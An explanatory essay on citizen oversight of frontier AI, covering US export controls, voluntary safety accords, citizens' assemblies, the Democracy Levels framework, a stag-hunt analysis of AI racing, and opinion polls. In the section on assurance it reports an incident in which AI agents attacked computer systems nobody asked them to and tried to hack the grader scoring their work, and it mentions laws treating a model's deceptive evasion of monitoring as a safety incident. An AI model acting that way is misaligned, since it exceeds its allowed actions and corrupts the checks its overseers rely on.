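# Democratic governance of advanced AI: citizens as overseers of its limits and its funding

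## Who decides about AI today, and what oversight by citizens would mean

Democratic governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means giving the public a share in deciding what AI systems may do and where the money, land and energy for them go. It is easily confused with "democratising AI", which often means only making AI tools open and easy to get. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. It defines AI as democratic when collective processes have substantively influenced or directly controlled its development and governance, and the participants in those processes have some kind of equality at an essential stage.

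Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Few firms can build it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, identifies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the leading developers in the United States. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

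### Boundary decisions and funding decisions

A boundary decision determines what AI systems may do, how fast companies may develop them, or when they may release them. The US Department of Commerce made one on 12 June 2026, when it applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both. Two weeks later, OpenAI made another. It had planned to open its model GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

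A funding decision concerns public money, ownership stakes, computing power, land or energy for AI. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told the White House budget office to find out which federal grant programmes had money for applicants developing AI that detects software vulnerabilities. A town council also makes a funding decision when it votes on rezoning farmland for a data centre, which houses the computers that run AI.

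Decisions about AI's limits and decisions about its funding overlap. More computing power makes AI more capable, so whoever pays for it also influences the pace of development. It is still useful to distinguish the two because different people make them and some are much harder to undo than others. The restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted under two weeks, whereas a finished data centre stands for decades.

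### Who takes these decisions at the end of 2026

Companies still make most decisions about AI's limits. They choose what to train and how fast, write the rules for their models' behaviour, and judge when a model is ready for release. When calls to slow frontier AI grew loud in September 2026, OpenAI joined Anthropic in a voluntary pledge to slow down (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

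Companies now have less freedom to decide who can use their new models. Under Executive Order 14409, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and may choose those partners together with officials. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. The export controls on Anthropic came ten days after Trump signed the order. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), another site's repost of a July story by the broadcaster CNBC, reports that the administration had begun deciding which companies and agencies could use new models first. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made that choice themselves.

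Whether this amounts to licensing is disputed. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. But Anthropic had announced in June that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a critic of this administration, calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) similarly describes a proposed federal licensing law as in effect a formal version of what the administration already does. The legal basis looks weak. A commentary in the law journal Just Security argues that officials could not lawfully require permits unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new one.

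No statute backs the companies' safety promises to the White House either. On 29 September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord on independent audits and internal controls. Duball classes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six have since accepted deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim for a first compliance review by an independent board committee. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

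Legislatures have so far mainly required disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws address catastrophic risk, which they define by the deaths, serious injuries or property damage resulting from a single incident. Both also count a model's use of deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls or monitoring as a safety incident, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, describes frontier rules as converging on a requirement that companies write, follow and publish a safety framework. Neither state requires companies to obtain approval before releasing a model. The European Union's AI Act is broader, covering general-purpose models as well as particular uses of AI. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing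 AI Governance*, notes that its negotiators largely excluded civil society from the crucial stages.

In the US Congress three proposals would go further, and none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws standing. They differ in how much they would take out of the companies' hands:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
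- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards and is the least prescriptive of the three.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let officials require limits on the growth of capabilities, or on the inputs to development.

Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but see its main fault as delay, since most of its measures would start only after 18 months. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the Act's sponsors describe it as a minimum that states can build on. Companies also influence this agenda. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers that draft much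 weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Funding decisions are spread more widely. Investors decide how much private capital the companies receive, and their stakes give them some influence over how the companies behave, although Ovadya and colleagues think shareholder pressure is slow and blunt. National governments award grants and contracts. Local authorities decide on land use and building permits, so they can stop a data centre that investors and ministers both want. Ordinary citizens influence these decisions mostly by voting for legislators and councillors. Public ownership of AI companies, which some have proposed, would give them another way to do so.

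### How citizens can take part

Ter-Minassian separates two democratic traditions. Participatory democracy aims for breadth, so as many people as possible vote, answer surveys or send comments. In deliberative democracy, which aims for depth, a smaller group takes the time to hear experts and discuss the arguments before deciding.

Elections, referendums and consultations (open invitations to comment on a plan) belong to the first tradition. Participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and vote on how to spend part of a public budget, mostly belongs to it too. Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls belong to the second. Both choose participants by lot, usually called sortition, with some balancing so that the group resembles the population. Members of a citizens' assembly learn about an issue, deliberate and write recommendations together. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey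 a random sample, give its members balanced information and small-group discussion, then survey them again and report how opinions changed, without asking the group for a joint text.

A result is advisory if those in power may ignore it and binding if they must carry it out. The table shows the usual practice, but individual cases vary.

| Form | Who takes part | How long it takes | Does the result bind? |
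|---|---|---|---|
| Election | All eligible voters | One vote every few years | Yes on who holds office, no on any single policy |
| Referendum | All eligible voters, on one question | One vote after weeks or months of campaigning | Depends on national or local law |
| Consultation | Anyone who responds, often organisations | Some weeks | No |
| Citizens' assembly | Some dozens to a few hundred people, by sortition | Several days or weekends, often over months | Usually advisory |
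| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often several hundred people | Commonly a weekend | Advisory |
| Participatory budgeting | Residents of a city or district | Some months, often every year | Often, within a fixed sum |

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, which began in 2019, shows what the fourth row involves. Organisers drew 150 people by lot and balanced them on six characteristics, including age, education and place of residence. Their task was to find socially just ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. They were paid, worked in five thematic groups with access to legal and technical experts, and met for seven sessions over several months. They produced 149 proposals, which the French president had promised to pass on "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulation. The government's 2021 climate law drew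 on the proposals but, Ter-Minassian reports, weakened several key ones, and most never took effect in their original form.

### The Democracy Levels

As the French case shows, the words "advisory" and "binding" can convey little about where power lies. Ovadya and colleagues offer a finer scale, modelled partly on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. It runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and tracks how much of a decision has passed from a "unilateral authority", such as a company or an official, to a democratic process. Their running example is a set of rules on how far AI systems may go in persuading people.

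At Level 0 the company writes the rules alone. At Level 1 it asks the public for recommendations, but it chooses when to ask and what to ask, and interprets the answers as it sees fit. At Level 2 the public process has to deliver finished rules, which take effect by default. The company can still amend or veto them, but only by a procedure or on criteria that it fixed beforehand. The step from Level 1 to Level 2 matters because the company can no longer defeat a proposal by doing nothing.

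At Level 3 the company loses its veto and must adopt the rules so long as they are feasible and fall within the process's remit. It still decides whether to hold a process at all. At Level 4 it gives up that choice by committing in advance to start a binding process whenever a stated condition arises, for instance before it deploys a new model. At Level 5 control of the process passes to a system of public bodies that check one another and decide when and how to consult, deliberate or vote.

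Each level applies to a single area of decision, so a company might be at Level 2 for releasing models and at Level 4 for setting their rules of behaviour. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Ovadya and colleagues put its rulings on individual posts at Level 4, because they bind Meta and are issued regularly, and its opinions on broader policy at Level 1, because Meta may decline to follow them. They add that the board was not designed to represent the public. A company can therefore reach a high level by giving power to a body that was designed for some other purpose.

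The framework therefore pairs the levels with a check on quality. The check covers the process (for example, whether participants are representative and well informed), the authority's ability to bind itself, and the wider public's trust. A process that is weak on these points should not move up the scale, because the authority might then bind itself to a poor decision. Not every decision belongs high on the scale, either. Under the framework, the moral case for handing over power is strongest where a decision affects third parties who cannot reasonably opt out, and where the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process. One example is the safety threshold that a model must meet before release.

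### Four tests of meaningful input

The scale measures the transfer of power. A citizen who gives up several weekends also needs to know whether the effort is worthwhile, and that depends on four things. Input is meaningful if it passes all four tests:

1. **Agenda.** Citizens can influence which questions come up and which options are open.
2. **Information.** They get the facts that bear on the decision, including those that the authority holds.
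3. **Effect.** What they conclude can change the outcome.
4. **Revision.** They can return to the decision later, when circumstances or their own views have changed.

These tests overlap with the framework. Information and effect correspond to items in its quality check, while agenda and revision depend largely on the powers that pass to the public at Levels 4 and 5. A process can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, a binding referendum passes on effect but fails on agenda if the government alone chose the question.

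The information test is demanding for frontier AI. The White House completed its framework for testing models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) could not establish which models it covered, as reported in *The Many Open Questions*. An article in Tech Policy Press accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could say what brings a model under review. A citizens' panel on model releases would lack the same information and have fewer ways to get it.

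In an ordinary online consultation, a ministry might post draft rules on AI and invite comments for six weeks. This gives citizens little control over the agenda, because the ministry chose the subject and wrote the draft, and no one has to take up other matters that respondents raise. It also informs them only partly, since everyone can read the draft but respondents cannot question an expert or hear from people who disagree.

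Public consultation belongs at Level 1. It can affect decisions, but its effect is very hard to verify. Brazil's legislators held hearings and seminars on their AI bill over several years, while the country's data protection authority ran a public consultation. Ter-Minassian found little detail on how the authority had used the contributions, and could not tell whether public comments had changed the bill. Even willing organisers can receive more contributions than they can handle. The French climate convention received more than 1,000 through its website, and its members lacked the time to consider them properly. Consultation also fails outright on revision, because it closes on a fixed date and only the ministry can open another.

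## Arguments for and against giving citizens authority over AI

When citizens are only consulted, a company or a ministry still makes the final decision. Writers who want citizens to have more authority rely on five main arguments, which are independent of one another. For example, someone who doubts that ordinary people understand AI may still want them as a check on the companies. Most of the arguments concern decisions about AI's limits, though some also apply to decisions about its funding.

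### Legitimacy

The simplest argument starts from who bears the risk.

1. People are entitled to a share in any decision that puts them in serious danger, if they cannot opt out of the danger.
2. Frontier AI puts nearly everyone in such danger, including people who never use it.
3. Companies and a few officials now make the decisions that determine how great the danger is.
4. The public is therefore entitled to a larger share in those decisions.

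Some of the evidence for the danger comes from the AI companies themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Yet even people who warn about AI tend to leave the public out of governing it. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement titled "We Must Act Now", which called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore asks who the "we" is and observes that the statement mentions society once, as a beneficiary.

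The claim most open to dispute is that people affected by AI are entitled to a share of authority over it. Interest rates also affect millions of people who did not set them, and few would want a public vote on each change. The case is stronger for frontier AI because the possible harm is so large and nobody can opt out of its effects. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing over power is strongest under similar conditions. Even so, a "share" could mean just a vote for the legislature that regulates AI companies.

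That answer works less well across borders. Germans can't vote for the US Congress, but they could easily be harmed if an American company lost control of a model. The argument is therefore strongest against letting any one country decide, however democratic it is. A global body would not necessarily have a better claim, since nobody elects those either.

Legitimacy does not favour caution either, because people harmed by delay, such as patients waiting for a cure, have the same claim to be heard as people who fear an accident. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

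### Values

Experts can estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Whether the benefits justify the risk depends on what people care about, and technical training does not give experts special authority on that. If both points are right, experts should supply the estimates and citizens should decide how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose evaluators judge that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people. They also expect the medical research it speeds up to save 5,000 lives a year. On average, the disaster would kill 1,000 people a year, so release would save a net 4,000 lives a year. Many people would still oppose release, because they give extra weight to catastrophes or because the disaster would kill different people from those the research saves. Expertise in machine learning does not make anyone better able to judge whether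 they are wrong.

Real estimates are seldom so firm. If one group of experts puts the yearly chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 10,000 lives by the first estimate and 100 by the second, so one is above 5,000 and the other is below it. Citizens then have to decide which experts to believe before they can apply their own values. Presentation also matters, because "about 1% over ten years" sounds worse than "1 in 1,000 a year" even though both describe the same risk.

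The argument is therefore a strong one against letting engineers alone decide how much risk is acceptable. It gives less support to any particular alternative, since elected politicians could make the same judgement.

### Knowledge

A bolder claim is that citizens would decide better. Estlund and Landemore, in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*, note that early advocates of deliberation valued it mostly for expressing respect and equality, and paid less attention to whether it reaches correct answers. Landemore's own work focuses on correctness. In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, Landemore (2013) argues that, other things being equal and under some assumptions, "more is smarter". Because an assembly can seat only so many people, she recommends choosing them at random to preserve the variety of ways they think.

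This argument draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, a problem has many possible solutions, some better than others. Each person starts with one solution and moves to better ones until they can't find an improvement. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, so the group stops only at a solution that none of them can improve. The theorem assumes a large pool of reasonably competent people and a problem hard enough that none of them always solves it alone. It also assumes that, for every solution short of the best, someone in the pool can find an improvement. Under these conditions, a large enough random group will outperform a group of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places.

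Suppose four possible rules for releasing a model are worth 40, 60, 80 and 100 points. Two engineers with the same training can improve the rule from 40 to 60 and from 60 to 80, but neither sees how to improve it further. A night-shift nurse could not have made those improvements, but knows how tired staff use a chatbot and can improve the rule from 80 to 100.

This assumes that the engineers will recognise the nurse's rule as better once they hear it. Benson, in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, calls this the "oracle assumption" and argues that Landemore's reliance on it leads her to underestimate how complex political problems are. The criticism applies with some force to frontier AI, because the effects of a release rule may take years to appear and nobody observes what the rejected rule would have done. Differences in values add to the problem. If some members care most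 about safety and others about cheap medicine, they may rank the rules differently even when they agree on every fact, and the discussion can stop at 80 because some of them see the next step as a loss.

A varied group of citizens will probably notice problems and options that specialists miss, but it may be no better than they are at choosing among the options. This is a stronger argument for giving citizens influence over the agenda than for giving them the final decision.

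### Power

The fourth argument is that citizens should have some authority over the few firms and governments that control frontier AI. It does not depend on citizens being wise. The power of these firms and governments is likely to grow as AI advances, and people with unchecked power tend to use it for their own ends. A check works only if those it restrains cannot choose or bribe the people who exercise it. Selecting citizens by lottery helps because a company cannot know in advance who will be chosen.

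OpenAI put its for-profit company under a board whose mission was humanity's interest. According to the campaign group Democracy Without Borders, it did so because that interest conflicts with profit. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed supplementing or replacing the board's appointed members with a citizens' assembly whose members come from all over the world.

Governments have conflicts of interest as well. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe states pushing public voices aside as they compete for dominance in AI. They consider national regulation ill suited to the problem because it mostly responds to harm after it happens. They are also advocates, as both are involved in setting up a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, which began in September 2024 with the backing of Brazil, Ireland and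 Vanuatu, among others.

A citizens' assembly cannot enforce anything by itself. No existing citizens' body could have imposed or stopped the June export controls on Anthropic's models. Binding authority has to come from law, and so from one of the powers that the assembly is supposed to check. There are also other ways to restrain companies, such as the worker activism that Patel and Wilson say halted a military AI project at Google.

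The power argument also applies to funding decisions. A company needs land, electricity and capital even if it disregards an assembly's opinion, so control over these resources gives the public leverage, at least as long as companies depend on people to supply them.

### Assurance

The newest argument for giving citizens authority over AI is that they can be a source of trust between rivals. It grew out of a series of calls in September 2026 to slow AI development.

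Amodei made the most detailed of them on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for a change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the grader scoring their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

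Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from their governments, on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and he lists more time for public deliberation as another benefit.

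Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and made the same promise about evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) found it hard to imagine companies restraining themselves with so much money at stake, especially if they could not be sure their competitors would do the same. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". Basu reports that the White House accord later that month also called for outside evaluators. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now also wants legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

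Some critics distrusted Amodei as the source of the plan. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that it would concentrate economic and technological power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

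Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, took up that question in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), eleven days after Amodei's essay. They describe a race among American companies nested inside a race between the United States and China. The fear that China will win is the main argument against binding rules for the companies. They compare both races to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. The stag stands for AI development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare for the lead that a company or country gets by racing on.

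One argument for giving citizens authority over AI has three premises: each player in the AI race would prefer joint restraint to racing, each races only for fear that someone else will, and a witness trusted by all sides could remove that fear. Its proponents conclude that the world needs such a witness, and they propose a global citizens' assembly.

#### How much trust restraint needs

In a hypothetical example, each player gets a payoff of 4 if everyone holds back, a player who races gets 3 whatever the others do, and a player who holds back while someone else races gets nothing.

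| | All the others hold back | At least one of them races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 3 |

Let *p* be a player's confidence that all the others will hold back. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3, so restraint is better only if *p* is above 75%.

Trust of 75% is enough with a single rival, but not with four. If the player thinks each rival is 90% likely to hold back, and the rivals decide independently, the chance that all four hold back is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Restraint is then worth only 2.6, so the player races even though each rival would very probably have kept its word. At 95% trust, the chance that all four hold back rises to about 81%, restraint is worth 3.3, and the player holds back. The player's choice changes at about 93%. A small gain in trust can therefore change the outcome, which explains why Landemore and Tang think that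 assurance could work without a world authority to coerce everyone.

In practice the rivals' choices would be linked, because they would all hear the same news. One report of cheating could end everyone's restraint at once. A witness that everybody believes would have the same effect if it reported bad news.

#### If racing ahead pays more

The analysis changes if a player who races while the others hold back gets more than joint restraint offers. If that payoff is 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, a player who races gets 5 when the others hold back and 3 when they race, while a player who holds back gets 4 or nothing in the same two cases. Racing is better in both, so all the players race and get 3 each, although they could have had 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because even a player who is certain that the others will hold back does better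 by racing.

Penalties can turn the game back into a stag hunt. Suppose that racing carries a 50% chance of detection and that detection lowers the player's payoff by 3, for example through lost access to chips. The expected penalty is 1.5, so racing yields 3.5 if the others hold back and 1.5 if they do not. A player again needs to be more than 75% confident that the others will hold back. A month earlier, Landemore had suggested roughly this kind of sanction for states and companies that refuse to join a global AI constitution, which would lose access to joint safety research and to favourable terms for computing power or chips. An assembly could help justify such sanctions but could not impose them.

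The game the players are in depends largely on what they believe about the danger. Landemore and Tang argue that a temporary lead is worth little because it might ruin everyone, including the leader. Trump's remark implies the opposite. Amodei's position is closer to Landemore and Tang's. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he holds that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. Better evidence about the danger might change the mind of a government that disagrees, but better information about its rivals will not.

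#### Why an assembly and not inspectors

Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification as well as a witness, and they credit the embedded evaluators with beginning the work of verification. They object that the labs both engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds the evaluators apply. That arrangement would not do much to reassure rival governments. A citizens' assembly, by contrast, would be independent of the labs and of national governments, and would represent the diversity of humanity.

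But inspectors could be independent too. Amodei compares a limit on AI's speed to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The superpowers checked those treaties with satellites and later with their own inspectors, without involving an assembly. But missiles are fairly easy to count once both sides have agreed what to count. Inspectors in an AI company can read training logs and measure computing power, but someone still has to decide how fast is too fast, and whether a company that technically obeyed a limit also respected its purpose. An assembly would be most useful for making those judgements, though it would still need inspectors to establish the facts.

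It is unclear whether the great powers would believe an assembly. The Chinese government might suspect the organisers, and the US government might doubt that members from China could speak freely. Landemore and Tang make a good argument that company-appointed evaluators are not enough, but their view that an assembly would be enough is only a plausible guess.

### Expertise, speed and secrecy

The most common objection to giving citizens authority over AI is that most people could not understand a technical safety evaluation, let alone tell whether it was well designed. Supporters usually reply that most ministers could not either. Ministers listen to advisers and then decide, and a citizens' assembly can do the same with more time for questions. The French climate convention worked this way, and it showed that lay people can handle a complicated brief, though not that their proposals were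 good. This argument is also stronger for decisions about acceptable risk than for working out why a model attacked a server.

The objection that citizen bodies are too slow is harder to answer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow and AI progress as fast. He notes that four years earlier AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the leading AI companies' software. The French convention met over several months. If Amodei was right in September that the danger was 6 to 12 months away, a similar body starting then might have reported too late.

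The blog post *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which favours government by sortition, replies that randomly chosen panels can reconvene quickly enough to match the pace of technology. It cites European citizens' panels that have brought together around 2,000 people. Those panels show that citizens can deliberate across a continent, but they are weak evidence about speed, because people who are called back quickly still need time to think. Landemore concedes much of the point. She would prefer a long process in as many countries as possible but fears there may be no time for it, so she proposes starting with a quick online consultation and adding slower stages later. A slowdown in AI would provide time to deliberate, but relying on one is somewhat circular when the pace of AI is itself under discussion.

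Some information is also too dangerous to share. If an assembly studied exactly how a model could help to build a biological weapon, more people would know the method. Members can often set a limit without learning the method, as long as they know that the model gives real help to an attacker, and how much. But they then cannot check the claim for themselves. Having two teams of evaluators report separately would help. Security clearance for a few members might also help, although the others would then have to trust those few.

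### Who briefs the assembly

Citizens who start with little knowledge depend on whoever informs them. An organiser can steer the result without lying, by choosing the question, speakers and reading material. Some members of the French convention felt that experts were steering the discussion, particularly where the advice conflicted with the members' own priorities. Activist groups also lobbied members near the venue.

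The danger is greatest when a company commissions the process meant to oversee it. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* lists the shortcomings of such exercises at AI companies: the labs control the agenda, the results do not bind them, and some processes use narrow samples or screen out people who know nothing about AI. Such screening is especially damaging because it excludes people whom sortition is meant to include. Using AI to summarise public input would not easily solve these problems, since Landemore warns that the models often reflect values more extreme than those of the average person in international surveys.

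Advocates mostly respond by proposing better designs. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already called for a global assembly to agree on AI's boundaries and local assemblies to write specific policies. It proposed that the United Nations commission the global assembly, that separate groups design and run it, and that former members of earlier assemblies help govern the process. This arrangement divides the influence among several parties but cannot remove it. Leaders in AI, for instance, would still help design the process. Letting members call their own witnesses and publishing everything they read would be a useful further safeguard, because outsiders could then see what is missing.

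Legislators also depend on briefings, and lobbyists can easily reach them. But legislators' years in the job give them a protection that assembly members usually lack. Someone who has heard an industry make the same promise several times will be more skeptical of it than someone hearing it for the first time.

### Does participation give the public a voice?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AI needs more participation at all. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the call to involve more people, more deeply, in more decisions about AI, from its design to its use. He has five objections:

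- No demand for legitimacy requires it.
- It duplicates institutions that already exist.
- It takes a great deal of time and money, which leads to injustices of its own.
- It is morally short-sighted and creates new oversights.
- It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it.

Himmelreich would improve the democratic quality of the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions.

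These objections do not all apply equally to citizens' authority over frontier AI. The objection that participation takes too much time is strong against consulting the public on every hiring algorithm, because people with two jobs and small children would take part least and those with free evenings would have more influence. It is much weaker against having a paid assembly, chosen by lot, make a few large decisions. The objection that citizens would duplicate existing oversight has also weakened somewhat since 2022. At the end of 2026, no US statute requires a company to obtain approval before it releases a frontier model, so an assembly would have little to duplicate.

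Himmelreich is right that participation can be a poor remedy for injustice, since an invitation to discuss a system gives people no power to stop it. But this could equally be a reason to give them more authority rather than less participation. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) examine eight sceptical arguments that they consider initially plausible but mistaken. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, and object only to dismissing it prematurely.

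*Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* cites Himmelreich for the view that the task belongs to existing political institutions, whether local, national or supranational. If so, the obvious candidate is an elected legislature, because every adult citizen can vote for it, it can pass binding laws, and voters can vote out its members. A citizens' assembly has none of these strengths. Landemore herself accepts that assemblies need official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results, and that only public authorities can provide them.

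Relying on legislatures alone has two problems. A national legislature answers to its own voters, but the risks of AI cross borders. It also decides on hundreds of subjects, and its members can rarely learn from an election what the public thinks about any one of them. These are reasons to supplement a legislature with a citizens' assembly rather than replace it.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against letting a randomly chosen body of citizens decide for everyone, because people who obey it are deferring blindly. Suppose 150 people study the evidence for months and decide that AI systems may design their own successors. Someone who did not take part has not heard the evidence, did not choose the members and cannot vote them out. If the decision binds, that person has to accept it simply because others reached it. Although the members resembled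 the public at the start, deliberation is meant to change and improve their views, so by the end they may no longer think as the public does. Lafont would still let such bodies challenge majorities and contribute to public debate.

The fact that people already defer to courts and central banks is a weak answer to Lafont's objection, because elected legislatures can change the laws those bodies work under. Ireland's experience is a better answer. Landemore and colleagues recount how citizens' assemblies there on marriage equality and abortion led to successful referendums and changes to the constitution. The assemblies deliberated first, and then every voter could accept or reject the result. This meets the objection within one country, though it takes more time. No global referendum exists, but a global assembly that acted only as a witness between rivals would mostly report its judgement,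 which people could weigh without having to obey it.

### Dividing the tasks

Several of these disputes become easier when the question is which decisions citizens should make. In an August blog post, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) separates four tasks that discussions of AI governance often run together. Xiyue considers assemblies very well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. Choosing an emergency response must be quick but also needs public consent, so Xiyue proposes that citizens set the limits of emergency action in advance and officials act within them. Assemblies are also suited to the fourth task, reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

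| Task | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what matters and how much risk is acceptable | Citizens' assembly | In advance |
| Set the limits of emergency powers | Citizens' assembly | In advance |
| Find out what went wrong in an incident | Technical experts | At once |
| Choose the response | Officials, within the limits | At once |
| Judge whether everyone acted legitimately | Citizens' assembly | Afterwards |

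Under this scheme, an assembly might decide that if AI agents attack outside systems without being instructed to, officials may suspend the model for up to 30 days and must publish their reasons if they want to extend the suspension. If an incident like the one at OpenAI happened a year later, engineers would trace the cause and officials could suspend the model the same afternoon. Three months after that, the assembly would reconvene, question the engineers and officials, and report on whether they had stayed within the rules.

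Having a citizens' assembly set limits in advance and review officials' actions afterwards does much to answer the objections about expertise and speed, and it reduces the need to share dangerous details. But the limits cover only the emergencies that members were able to imagine, and a vague clause for everything else would return those decisions to officials. The review would also achieve little if officials faced no consequences for breaking the rules, or if the company could withhold its logs. Members would still depend on whoever briefs them.

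The scheme also helps show where Landemore and Tang's witness fits. Inspectors would do the verifying, which is close to diagnosis. The assembly would compare their findings with limits that citizens had set beforehand, and say publicly whether a company or a country had kept its commitments.

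## What opinion surveys show about the public's wish to decide

Asking citizens to set limits on AI makes more sense if they want limits and want a part in setting them. Opinion surveys are the quickest way to find out, but reports of them often treat three questions as one: whether AI is moving too fast, whether governments should regulate it, and who should decide. US pollsters have good data on the first two and much less on the third.

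### Is AI moving too fast?

Hendrix collected five national US polls from 2026. The online polling firm YouGov conducted two of them, one with The Economist and one with CBS News. AP-NORC is a joint centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Margins of error are in percentage points.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question, in brief | Result | Democrats | Republicans |
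|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters (±3.4) | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults (±2.9) | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults (±3.5) | Should US companies stop or slow work on powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or go faster? | 77% stop or slow | Not published | Not published |
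| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults (±2.5) | Should US companies stop, slow, maintain or speed up AI research and development? | 55% stop or slow | 68% | 41% |
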